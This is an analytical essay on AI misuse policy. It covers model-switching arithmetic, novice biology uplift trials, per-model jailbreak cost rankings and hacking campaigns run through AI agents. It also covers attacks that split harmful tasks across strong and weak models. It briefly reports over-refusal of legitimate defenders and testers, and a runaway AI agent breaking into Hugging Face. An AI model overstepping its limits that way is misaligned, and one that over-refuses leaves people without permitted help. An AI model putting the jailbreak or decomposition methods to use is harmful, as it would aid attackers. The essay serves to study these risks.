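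A more serious difficulty is that no authority covers every developer. California, New York and the European Union have separate laws that draw on the companies' own frameworks. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice appears to let a company consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect its own against theft and tampering, so regulation may also allow the upward drift in risk. Bernardi and colleagues expect some countries to stay permissive whatever others require. They also think it would be impractical and undesirable for governments to supervise ever smaller developers as costs fall. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for safety, and that countries harmonise their rules, but it offers no way to bind a country that declines.

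Partial coverage can still help. If the best models inside the agreement would score 90 without limits and the best permissive model outside it scores 60, the agreement keeps the capability available for misuse at 60 until outside developers catch up.

A minimum also can't affect models that people have already downloaded. If the best of these scores 40, new rules can stop the level from rising but can't bring it below 40. Tse and colleagues accept that once an open-weight model proves too dangerous, the response has to come from elsewhere in society. Bernardi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI generally and want governments and companies to invest in detecting misuse, blocking the harm and repairing the damage.

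## The view that limits inside models matter little either way

The cases for varied limits and for a common minimum both assume that a misuser's success depends heavily on what models will tell them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that assumption. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that whether an answer causes harm depends mostly on circumstances outside the model.

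### What a model can't see

Their first example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a link or an attachment. The email reads like any other. The danger is in the linked page, which is never shown to the model, so a developer couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether. Disinformation presents the same problem, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of real news and add misleading context afterwards.

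Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about biological weapons. They hold that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions along the way would be about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

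People who hold this view allow exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. They also don't call safety training useless.

The phishing argument shows that limits stop marketers along with fraudsters, but only the argument about hard steps implies that variety in limits barely changes the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that a misuser has a 90% chance of finding the information for a biological attack, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of delivering the weapon. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.18%. Models that answered every question would raise the chance of finding the information to 100%, but the chance of success only to 0.20%. If they also doubled the misuser's chance of doing the laboratory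 work, the chance of success would reach 0.40%. That is still small, but the expected harm would more than double, and a successful attack could kill a great many people.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where misusers put a model's output to use. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing no matter who wrote the message. One equivalent in biology is checking orders for synthetic DNA. The United States has imposed new rules on this, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. These defences work equally well whether the misuser's model was strict, lax or stolen.

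They see one advantage in closed models. A developer can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the prospect of a ban or prosecution may deter some people. They also concede that downstream defences impose a large cost on everyone else, and think developers should bear part of it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take a broader position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they favour a wide portfolio of defences, in which aligning models (making them behave as intended) is only one part. They call society's resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on restricting access to those models. This position allows limits inside models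 some role, and it is easier to defend than the claim that those limits hardly matter.

### Two trials with novices

Experiments can address whether models help with the hard steps. Two research teams published controlled trials with novices in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran theirs at a laboratory bench (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*), and Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran theirs at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

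| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience | 57, of whom 47 had a science or engineering background |
| Work | Five hands-on tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and programming tasks, some taking up to 13 hours |
| Models | All the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers | Leading ones from the same companies, and others |
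| Several models at once? | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it finished the core tasks | Accuracy of about 17% with AI and 5% without it |

The lab tasks together modelled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference just short of statistical significance, and succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

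Almost everyone had expected AI to help more than it did in the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 27% finishing the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

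This is good evidence for the third view. The AI group had better access than most misusers could expect after being refused. It had several leading models with their classifiers switched off, and it still gained little. The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a misuser would have to obtain.

The trial is weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A determined misuser might learn to use them better over several months. The trial also didn't study trained biologists.

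*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) poses a more serious challenge, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, people first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which is computer work, and then join them by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination and method that could have worked, and that 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group as having requested the right pieces. Because only 12 completed the task, clumsy handwork seemed to be the obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

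They attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, a result that depends partly on the errors of mid-2025 models can't establish how much later models help people.

How long the remaining barrier would hold depends on which skills a misuser needs. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics. Hong and colleagues' trial supports both sides, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells but fewer than 7% completed the whole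 core sequence. Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes also suggests that basic competence is not enough, since well-staffed programmes failed too.

AI helped novices a lot on computer-based tasks. The accuracy figures in the table mean that novices with AI had 4.16 times the internet-only group's odds of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI did better than that group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. These novices also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

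The exception was a long virology problem, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%. Everyone attempting it received the main published paper on the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed AI's advantage, though a missing instruction and some refusals complicate the comparison. If they are right, the claim that the information is already public needs qualifying, because the information for the other tasks was public too, but novices without AI often couldn't find or use it.

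Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and they conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the participants were answering test questions rather than asking for help with a weapon, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Neither trial gave anyone only one model, so neither can show whether having several made a difference. Access to several models evidently didn't guarantee that people got the best out of them. About half of Zhang and colleagues' AI group expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and the novices often scored lower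 than the best model did alone.

Studies of single models can't yet provide the missing evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system to Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory, but their study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was a pilot.

### Why hacking is different

Someone who attacks a computer system needs no laboratory or rare materials. A model's output can itself be the working tool, and the attacker can immediately try it on a target already connected to the internet. A failed attempt may take minutes, compared with days for a failed cell culture. Most of the steps that protect the public in biology are therefore missing from cyberattacks.

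Suppose that writing a working attack is the only hard step in hacking, and that a permissive model raises a misuser's chance of doing it from 5% to 50%. The chance of a successful attack then rises by 45 percentage points. In the earlier example, the same tenfold gain in laboratory skill would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.18% to 1.8%. A strict limit that no other model undercuts would prevent far more successful attacks in hacking than in biology, although each hacking attack would usually do less damage.

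Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, however, applies fully to hacking. A security engineer and a criminal look for the same flaws in the same programs, and the model usually can't tell them apart. Limits on hacking therefore affect the outcome more, but they also hinder more legitimate work. For example, Fable 5.2's filters block staged attacks even by people testing their own systems.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models posed a low marginal risk when used to find software flaws automatically. They also asked testers to give early warning of any model that could automate an entire attack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. By then, Microsoft and OpenAI had caught hacking groups using language models. The 2024 judgement is a poor guide to current models, because Mythos 5.2 rediscovered about nine in ten of the published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's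 test.

Kapoor and colleagues' newer work gives a reason to expect cybersecurity and biology to diverge further. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, and an AI system practising on test networks gets the same immediate feedback. Biological experiments give slower and more ambiguous results. By this reasoning, models should become useful to hackers sooner than to novice biologists.

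The argument for preferring downstream defences holds up well for software, because software companies can usually respond faster than health services and can use the same models that find the flaws to help fix them. These defences are weakest at the many small organisations that install patches late or never.

### What agents do to the physical barrier

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, create some of the same conditions in biology as in hacking. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on three computer-based tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every model scored above the median human expert, though only nine to thirteen experts attempted each task.

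Another of the three tasks tested whether a model would help someone get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models refused even though the researchers had disguised the purpose, but several other capable models, some of them open-weight, rarely refused anything. This counts against the third view, which treats downstream defences as a substitute for limits inside models. If a model can help defeat a downstream check, how well the check works depends partly on the model's limits.

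Agents are still unreliable with specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models for the research organisation RAND. Many scored about 80% when they were asked to name a suitable program for a stated purpose, but all did worse on realistic scenarios, and most couldn't operate the programs consistently. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* predicts that agents will widen the range of people who can do biological design and let experts test many more designs. It also raises the possibility that AI systems will eventually do the laboratory work.

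*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an early version of such a laboratory, AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People still configured the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. Turner points out that the AutoDNA study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work this way. The person making a request needs less skill, but the people who run the laboratory still need a lot, and they can refuse the request. Automated laboratories are therefore a natural place for the kind of check Narayanan and Kapoor favour, provided that a misuser can't build one privately.

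## Whether a misuser refused by one model can turn to another

After a refusal, a misuser can give up, look for a way past the same model's safeguards, or try a different model. Varied knowledge limits do little harm and may do some good if nearly everyone gives up, but if most misusers try another model, variety mainly gives them more chances to get help.

### The arithmetic of switching

Let *p* be the chance that a model gives a particular misuser the help they want, and suppose that help from one model is enough. If the models fail independently, a misuser who tries *n* of them gets nothing only when all of them refuse, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of success is therefore

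1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, this gives the 41% calculated earlier for five models, and 65% for ten. The chance stays at 10% if the models always fail together, and falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%, if the misuser needs three models to comply and they fail independently.

Not everyone tries a second model. Let *s* be the share of misusers who keep going until a model helps them or they have tried all five, and let the rest ask one model and stop. The average chance of success across all misusers is

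(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

If a fifth of misusers switch models, about 16% of all misusers succeed (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.41), and the switchers account for about half of those successes.

Suppose next that one of the five developers removes the knowledge from its model entirely. If people who don't switch are spread evenly across the models, a fifth of them now ask a model that can't help, and their average chance falls from 10% to 8%. Switchers still have four useful models and a 34% chance. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.34, or about 13%.

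| Share of misusers who switch | Five models that fail independently | The same, but one lacks the knowledge | Five models that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| All | 41% | 34% | 10% |

Independent failure never gives misusers a lower average chance of success than shared failure, but it can spread the successes out. Suppose 100 misusers are split evenly among five models, nobody switches, and each model has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets all its misusers succeed. On average, ten misusers succeed whether or not the models share their flaws. With shared flaws, there is a 10% chance that all 100 succeed at once. With independent flaws, that chance is one in 100,000, although there is a 41% chance that at least one group of 20 succeeds. The difference matters if police, hospitals or software companies could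 cope with 20 attacks but not with 100.

Switching between models removes this benefit. If all 100 misusers are willing to try every model, one weak model is enough to serve them all, and the chance that all 100 succeed rises to 41%. Independent failures therefore make it less likely that every misuser succeeds if each stays with one model, but more likely if they switch.

The calculation assumes that the five models are equally capable and equally likely to fail, that trying another one takes no money or effort, and that people who ask only one model choose evenly among the five. The last assumption matters for a developer deciding whether to remove knowledge from its model. Removal lowers the overall figure from 16% to about 10% if 60% of the people who don't switch use that model, but only to about 15% if 2% of them do.

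Trying another model also takes effort. If half of the people still looking gave up after each refusal, a misuser's chance of success with five models would be about 18% instead of 41%. Closing misusers' accounts or alerting the police could also keep some of them from trying another model. The least realistic assumption is that all models are equally likely to fail, since tests of real models show that their failure rates differ widely.

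### What it costs to get past each model

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the closed flagship models of four companies for FAR.AI. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with little legitimate use, which outside experts checked, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

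A program assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques, and one experienced tester wrote another 500. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per field and kept only those that worked on at least half. A second round with 24 new requests eliminated more. The researchers then ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests, and counted a jailbreak as universal for a model in a given field if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

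| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None | None | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None | None | More than $14,000, if one exists |

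A misuser who is free to switch pays the lowest of these prices, which is $58. It would stay at $58 if Anthropic and OpenAI made their safeguards ten times as expensive to defeat, and even if Google matched them. If SpaceXAI matched them and Google did not, the price would rise to $278. It would pass $14,000 only if Google and SpaceXAI both matched them. Almost anyone can afford $58 or $278. A price of $14,000 would put off many people acting alone, but not a government or a successful criminal gang.

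Finding the weakest model isn't hard either. Someone who knew nothing about the four models could spend $300 on each in turn, or at most $1,200 in total. A misuser can also read FAR.AI's ranking, which it publishes to put pressure on the companies at the bottom.

Which model is cheapest to jailbreak depends on the subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs only $24 in cybersecurity. In biology, however, none of the tester's 500 jailbreaks was universal for Grok 4.5, whereas ten were for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI had evidently strengthened its safeguards in biology, while those in other fields stayed about as weak or became weaker. A misuser interested in pathogens and one interested in hacking may therefore end up with different models.

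Differences between companies also lasted from one version to the next. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. A misuser who learns which company's models have weak safeguards can probably rely on that for a while.

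Switching helps misusers more when models have unequal limits. Suppose four of five models have a 1% chance of helping and the fifth has a 46% chance, which keeps the average at 10%. A misuser who tries all five succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 41% when the models are equal. If a fifth of misusers switch, the overall chance is 17.6%. Removing the knowledge from one of the four strict models lowers it to 17.4%, while removing it from the fifth lowers it to 1.4%. Removal from any one model appeared moderately useful in the calculation with equal models, but with unequal models nearly all the benefit comes from changing the one with the weakest limits. This is also the reasoning behind FAR.AI's proposal for a common minimum.

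### How far to trust the prices

The dollar figures apply to a misuser who has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues consider them a good guide to which model is harder to break, but not to what a particular criminal would spend. Expertise seems to matter a great deal, since 77% of the tester's jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

A zero in the table also does not mean that a model is secure. The tests, like FAR.AI's minimum standard, left out adaptive jailbreaks, which work best against the models that resist everything else. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests carried out with leading developers, that the team eventually got past every frontier model it tried, though newer models took far more work.

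The US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak for cybersecurity work, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after dealing with the problem, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. While Fable 5 was restricted, the public could still use GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, but so could misusers. Anthropic's own comparison found that several less capable models could do much of the same work.

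Other limitations make the weak models look better than they are. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Timm and colleagues say these errors don't change the models' ranking. They also tested only conversations, not agents that use tools.

The figure of 385 could also be too high, because the researchers judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so some of the 385 may have produced confident but wrong answers. Timm and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. Even if it doesn't, a misuser who got poor answers from one jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would have had many others to try.

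The tests also omitted open-weight models. If one of these were capable enough and its safeguards were easy to remove, a misuser could use it for less than any of the four prices.

### Whether a jailbreak works on more than one model

Each of the 1,500 jailbreaks was tested on all four models, so the results also show how often one jailbreak works on several models. No jailbreak that was universal for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

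The overlap between the two weak models was large. Of the tester's 500 jailbreaks, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal for both, though not necessarily in the same field. At least half of the jailbreaks that were universal for Gemini were also universal for Grok. The tester hadn't tuned the set to any particular model, which makes the overlap more informative, but had deliberately favoured techniques with a good record, which probably made it larger than it would be among jailbreaks in general.

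Timm and colleagues also compared the individual techniques they used to build the jailbreaks. Some raised the success rate in both weak models and in every field, while others helped mainly with one model or field. The researchers found that general methods carry over better than exact wording, partly because developers quickly block any jailbreak that circulates widely.

A misuser gains less by switching to a model that shares the first one's strengths, because it will refuse the same person. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of failing to refuse a misuser, half from a flaw that all five share and half from flaws of its own. A misuser who tries all five then succeeds about 27.5% of the time, compared with 10% if the models were identical and 41% if they were independent.

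Shared jailbreaks also make repairs less effective. If a jailbreak works on two models and one developer fixes the flaw, a misuser can keep using it on the other model. If it works on only one, the misuser has to search for a new jailbreak after the repair, though for Grok 4.5 a search costs only about $58.

These tests can't establish whether the two strong models share weaknesses. Measuring that would require finding jailbreaks for each model and counting how many work on both. Models from different companies may share weaknesses, given the earlier finding that language models became vulnerable to more of the same attacks after training on one model's outputs.

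### What real misusers have done

The best records come from hacking, because intruders leave traces in their victims' systems. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and another commercial model.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group went after more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them. People chose the targets and gave instructions at important points, while AI agents chose most of the individual steps. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second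 model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. CrowdStrike had never seen this group use AI before, and the group's list of targets grew when it started using AI.

The group used ARTEX, software that connects a model to hacking tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, judging by its documentation, ARTEX can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or any service with a programming interface like OpenAI's. Hackers can therefore probably switch models without rebuilding their tools. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

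None of this shows that a stricter model had refused the group. Hackers may prefer DeepSeek for other reasons, including price. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity with Chinese hackers to weak safeguards, low running costs and good performance. TeamT5's researchers had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and they believe hackers find it too expensive. The reporters Ding and Anderson add that open-weight models appeal to hackers because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings.

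An earlier CrowdStrike report on four hacking groups also concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns on a larger scale is the budget for using a model, not the difficulty of building the software around it, according to Geller (2026) in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents that planned the work read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $1,400 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5. A group that spends that much on a single victim would hardly notice the $58 needed to jailbreak a weak model, but it would notice a difference in running costs. A strict model therefore protects the public less against large campaigns if a lax one is also cheaper to run.

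Yet misusers also use strict models. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a company selling hacking software had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. TeamT5's chief analyst told reporters that Chinese hackers value Western models highly but have to work harder to get past their safeguards. In a campaign Deepwatch described in July 2026, hackers used DeepSeek to plan and Claude Code to carry out the plans.

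Developers' reports confirm that strict limits don't send every misuser elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted several malicious uses of Claude over the previous eight months (The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*, 2026). They included a suspected Russian espionage campaign, activity by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, and software development for missiles, drones and other conventional weapons. If every well-informed misuser went to the least restricted model, Anthropic should have found little of this. More plausibly, misusers weigh ability, price and limits together, and will put up with some refusals to use a better model.

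Less skilled misusers also move between models. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes an inexperienced hacker who took data from at least 14 companies with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Researchers read the hacker's complete history of requests after the owner of a server the hacker had taken over contacted them. The hacker got past Claude's safeguards easily, except when Claude refused to help steal data from a private individual and their family, and so usually had no need to switch. The case is unusually informative because the evidence came from the misuser's own record instead of one company's logs, but it is a single case, and it became known only because the hacker was careless.

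### What the records miss

A developer can see which accounts it closes and which requests its model refuses, but it normally can't see what the same person later asks another company's model. Anthropic's report therefore shows that people misused Claude, but not whether they stopped, opened another account or moved to DeepSeek after Anthropic intervened. Closing accounts may not stop a well-organised user even on the same service. Anthropic alleges that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training other models.

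Security companies that investigate break-ins may recover the instructions that hackers gave to the model they ended up using, but they rarely find the requests that another model refused before the attack. A hacker who chose DeepSeek from the start would look the same to them as one who turned to it after ten refusals by Claude. They also can't always tell which model was involved, as with the second one in the Vapor Panda campaign.

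Successful attacks are also the wrong sample for estimating the share of refused misusers who switch models. Reports of break-ins leave out people who gave up after one refusal, which makes switching look more common than it is. People who switched to an open-weight model on a private computer may not appear in any record, which would make switching look rarer. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

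The only clearly documented case of a user switching models after a refusal involved a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by a runaway AI agent. The leading American models declined to analyse the data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted users.

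This shows that a refused user could quickly find an adequate substitute, at least for that task. Hugging Face had expert staff and no reason to hide, so switching was easier for it than it would be for a nervous amateur. But anyone could download GLM-5.2, including the people the American models were meant to stop. Organised hackers already use several models, so it is reasonable to assume that nearly all of them would switch, as in the bottom row of the first table. The share could be far lower among people acting on impulse.

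There is almost no evidence on this in biology. Someone who asks several models about a pathogen and goes no further doesn't break into any system or leave a victim who might call an investigator. A controlled trial could measure the share of people who turn to another model after a refusal by giving volunteers harmless tasks and several models with different limits, then recording what they do when one refuses. The two recent trials with novices gave people several models at once, but neither was designed to measure this. Developers could also compare records of closed accounts, as banks do with suspected fraud, though that would miss anyone who had moved to a model running on their own computer.

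## Whether partial help from several models can be combined

Someone who tries to misuse several models may not find one that supplies everything, but each might supply a part. If the parts are hard to combine, differences in what the models know protect the public, much as Groves protected the atomic bomb project by restricting what each worker knew. But a misuser who can easily combine the parts can use each model to fill the gaps in the others.

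Suppose a project has six parts and each of six models withholds a different one. Any given part is available from the other five models, so a misuser who can use all six can get every part. The misuser then only has to join the parts, which takes five steps. The chance of finishing is about 3% (0.5⁵) if each step succeeds half the time, and about 77% if each succeeds 95% of the time.

A misuser can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless and ask for each separately, so that no single request gives a model a reason to refuse. This can work with one model, but a misuser with several can send each part to the most capable model that will answer it.

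### Pairs of models that succeed where each fails

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) formalized the problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A misuser has access to a set of models. In each round, the misuser chooses a model and a prompt based on everything learned so far, and receives an output *o*. A test *r* gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is the harmful result the misuser wants, and 0 otherwise. The misuser succeeds by getting such an output within *N* rounds.

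Combining help from copies of one model is ordinary misuse of a single model. Using several models helps only when they have what Jones and colleagues call "distinct-but-complementary strengths". In their experiments, one model was capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was willing but much less capable.

In each of the main experiment's 300 tasks, the misuser wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. For comparison, the researchers also tested each model on its own, both by asking for the whole program at once and by splitting the task and giving it both parts. The second comparison shows whether splitting alone explains the result.

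| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero on its own both ways because it nearly always refused. Its pairing with Llama 2 70B is the best-known result and also showed the largest gain. Mixtral gained only six percentage points from working with Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 2 13B was too weak to benefit much. In a second experiment, on scripts for hacking, the best pair succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the better of the two models alone.

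Jones and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They used another AI model, GPT-4, to judge whether the programs worked, and the tasks were synthetic. They also made only modest attempts to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks.

The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages are out of date. Current open-weight models could probably write many of these programs unaided. The paper's lasting finding is that as long as the best model that refuses harmful requests is more capable than the best model that doesn't, the first can help the second.

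Combining models complicates the claim that the least restricted model determines the risk. Suppose one model's help is worth 5 points out of 100 to a misuser and another's is worth 40. If the two together are worth 60, the stricter model has added 20 points without answering any harmful requests. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing a model after release, since any new model elsewhere creates new combinations.

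### Results on later models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Its questions are meant to be ones that strong models refuse, weak models get wrong, and strong models without limits can answer. Only about 1% of 4,800 candidates met all the conditions, leaving 50 questions in biology and some in cybersecurity.

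OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, and 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaking methods. It answered 45.3% when a weak model split the questions and assembled the answers, and 50.6% after the researchers trained the weak model to split questions better. Splitting had less of an advantage over jailbreaks against more permissive models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% when asked directly, 82.0% with splitting and 88.7% with the best jailbreaks. Developers with the strictest limits therefore can't prevent misuse just by making their models resist every known jailbreak, because a misuser can get help without ever making a harmful request.

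The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the gain because the test was multiple choice and refusals counted as wrong answers. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and the weak model alone did little better than that. The useful gain was therefore closer to 25 points than 49.

Brown and colleagues also found that, on questions the strong model was willing to answer, splitting the question did worse than asking the model directly. Some of the answer is lost when a weak model splits up a problem it doesn't understand and then has to put the parts back together. This slightly supports the compartments argument, though a misuser facing a refusal would gladly accept a worse answer.

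The most recent test, Microsoft's *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), used hacking exercises that a weaker local model had failed alone and that a stronger model refused when asked directly. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of 14 of these with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved 2 of 21 with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 15 with Claude Opus 4.8. On a harder set based on real software projects, another local model of about 30 billion parameters solved none of 35.

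These refusals were partly artificial, because the researchers had given the strong models an extra instruction to be strict. The instruction let the researchers identify abilities that a model has but withholds, and it applied the same policy to direct and split requests. However, the public versions may have helped with some of the exercises anyway.

Russinovich and colleagues also had an AI judge score answers about a hypothetical biological weapon on a 100-point scale. The local model averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with better software around it, and 83.1 with a strong model's help as well. More than half of the improvement came from the software. Nobody tested whether the higher-scoring answers would have worked.

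In all of these experiments, the quality of the model that combines the parts matters as much as that of the model that supplies them. Dividing knowledge among models hinders a misuser who has only a weak model to combine the parts, but it becomes less effective each time a more capable open-weight model is released.

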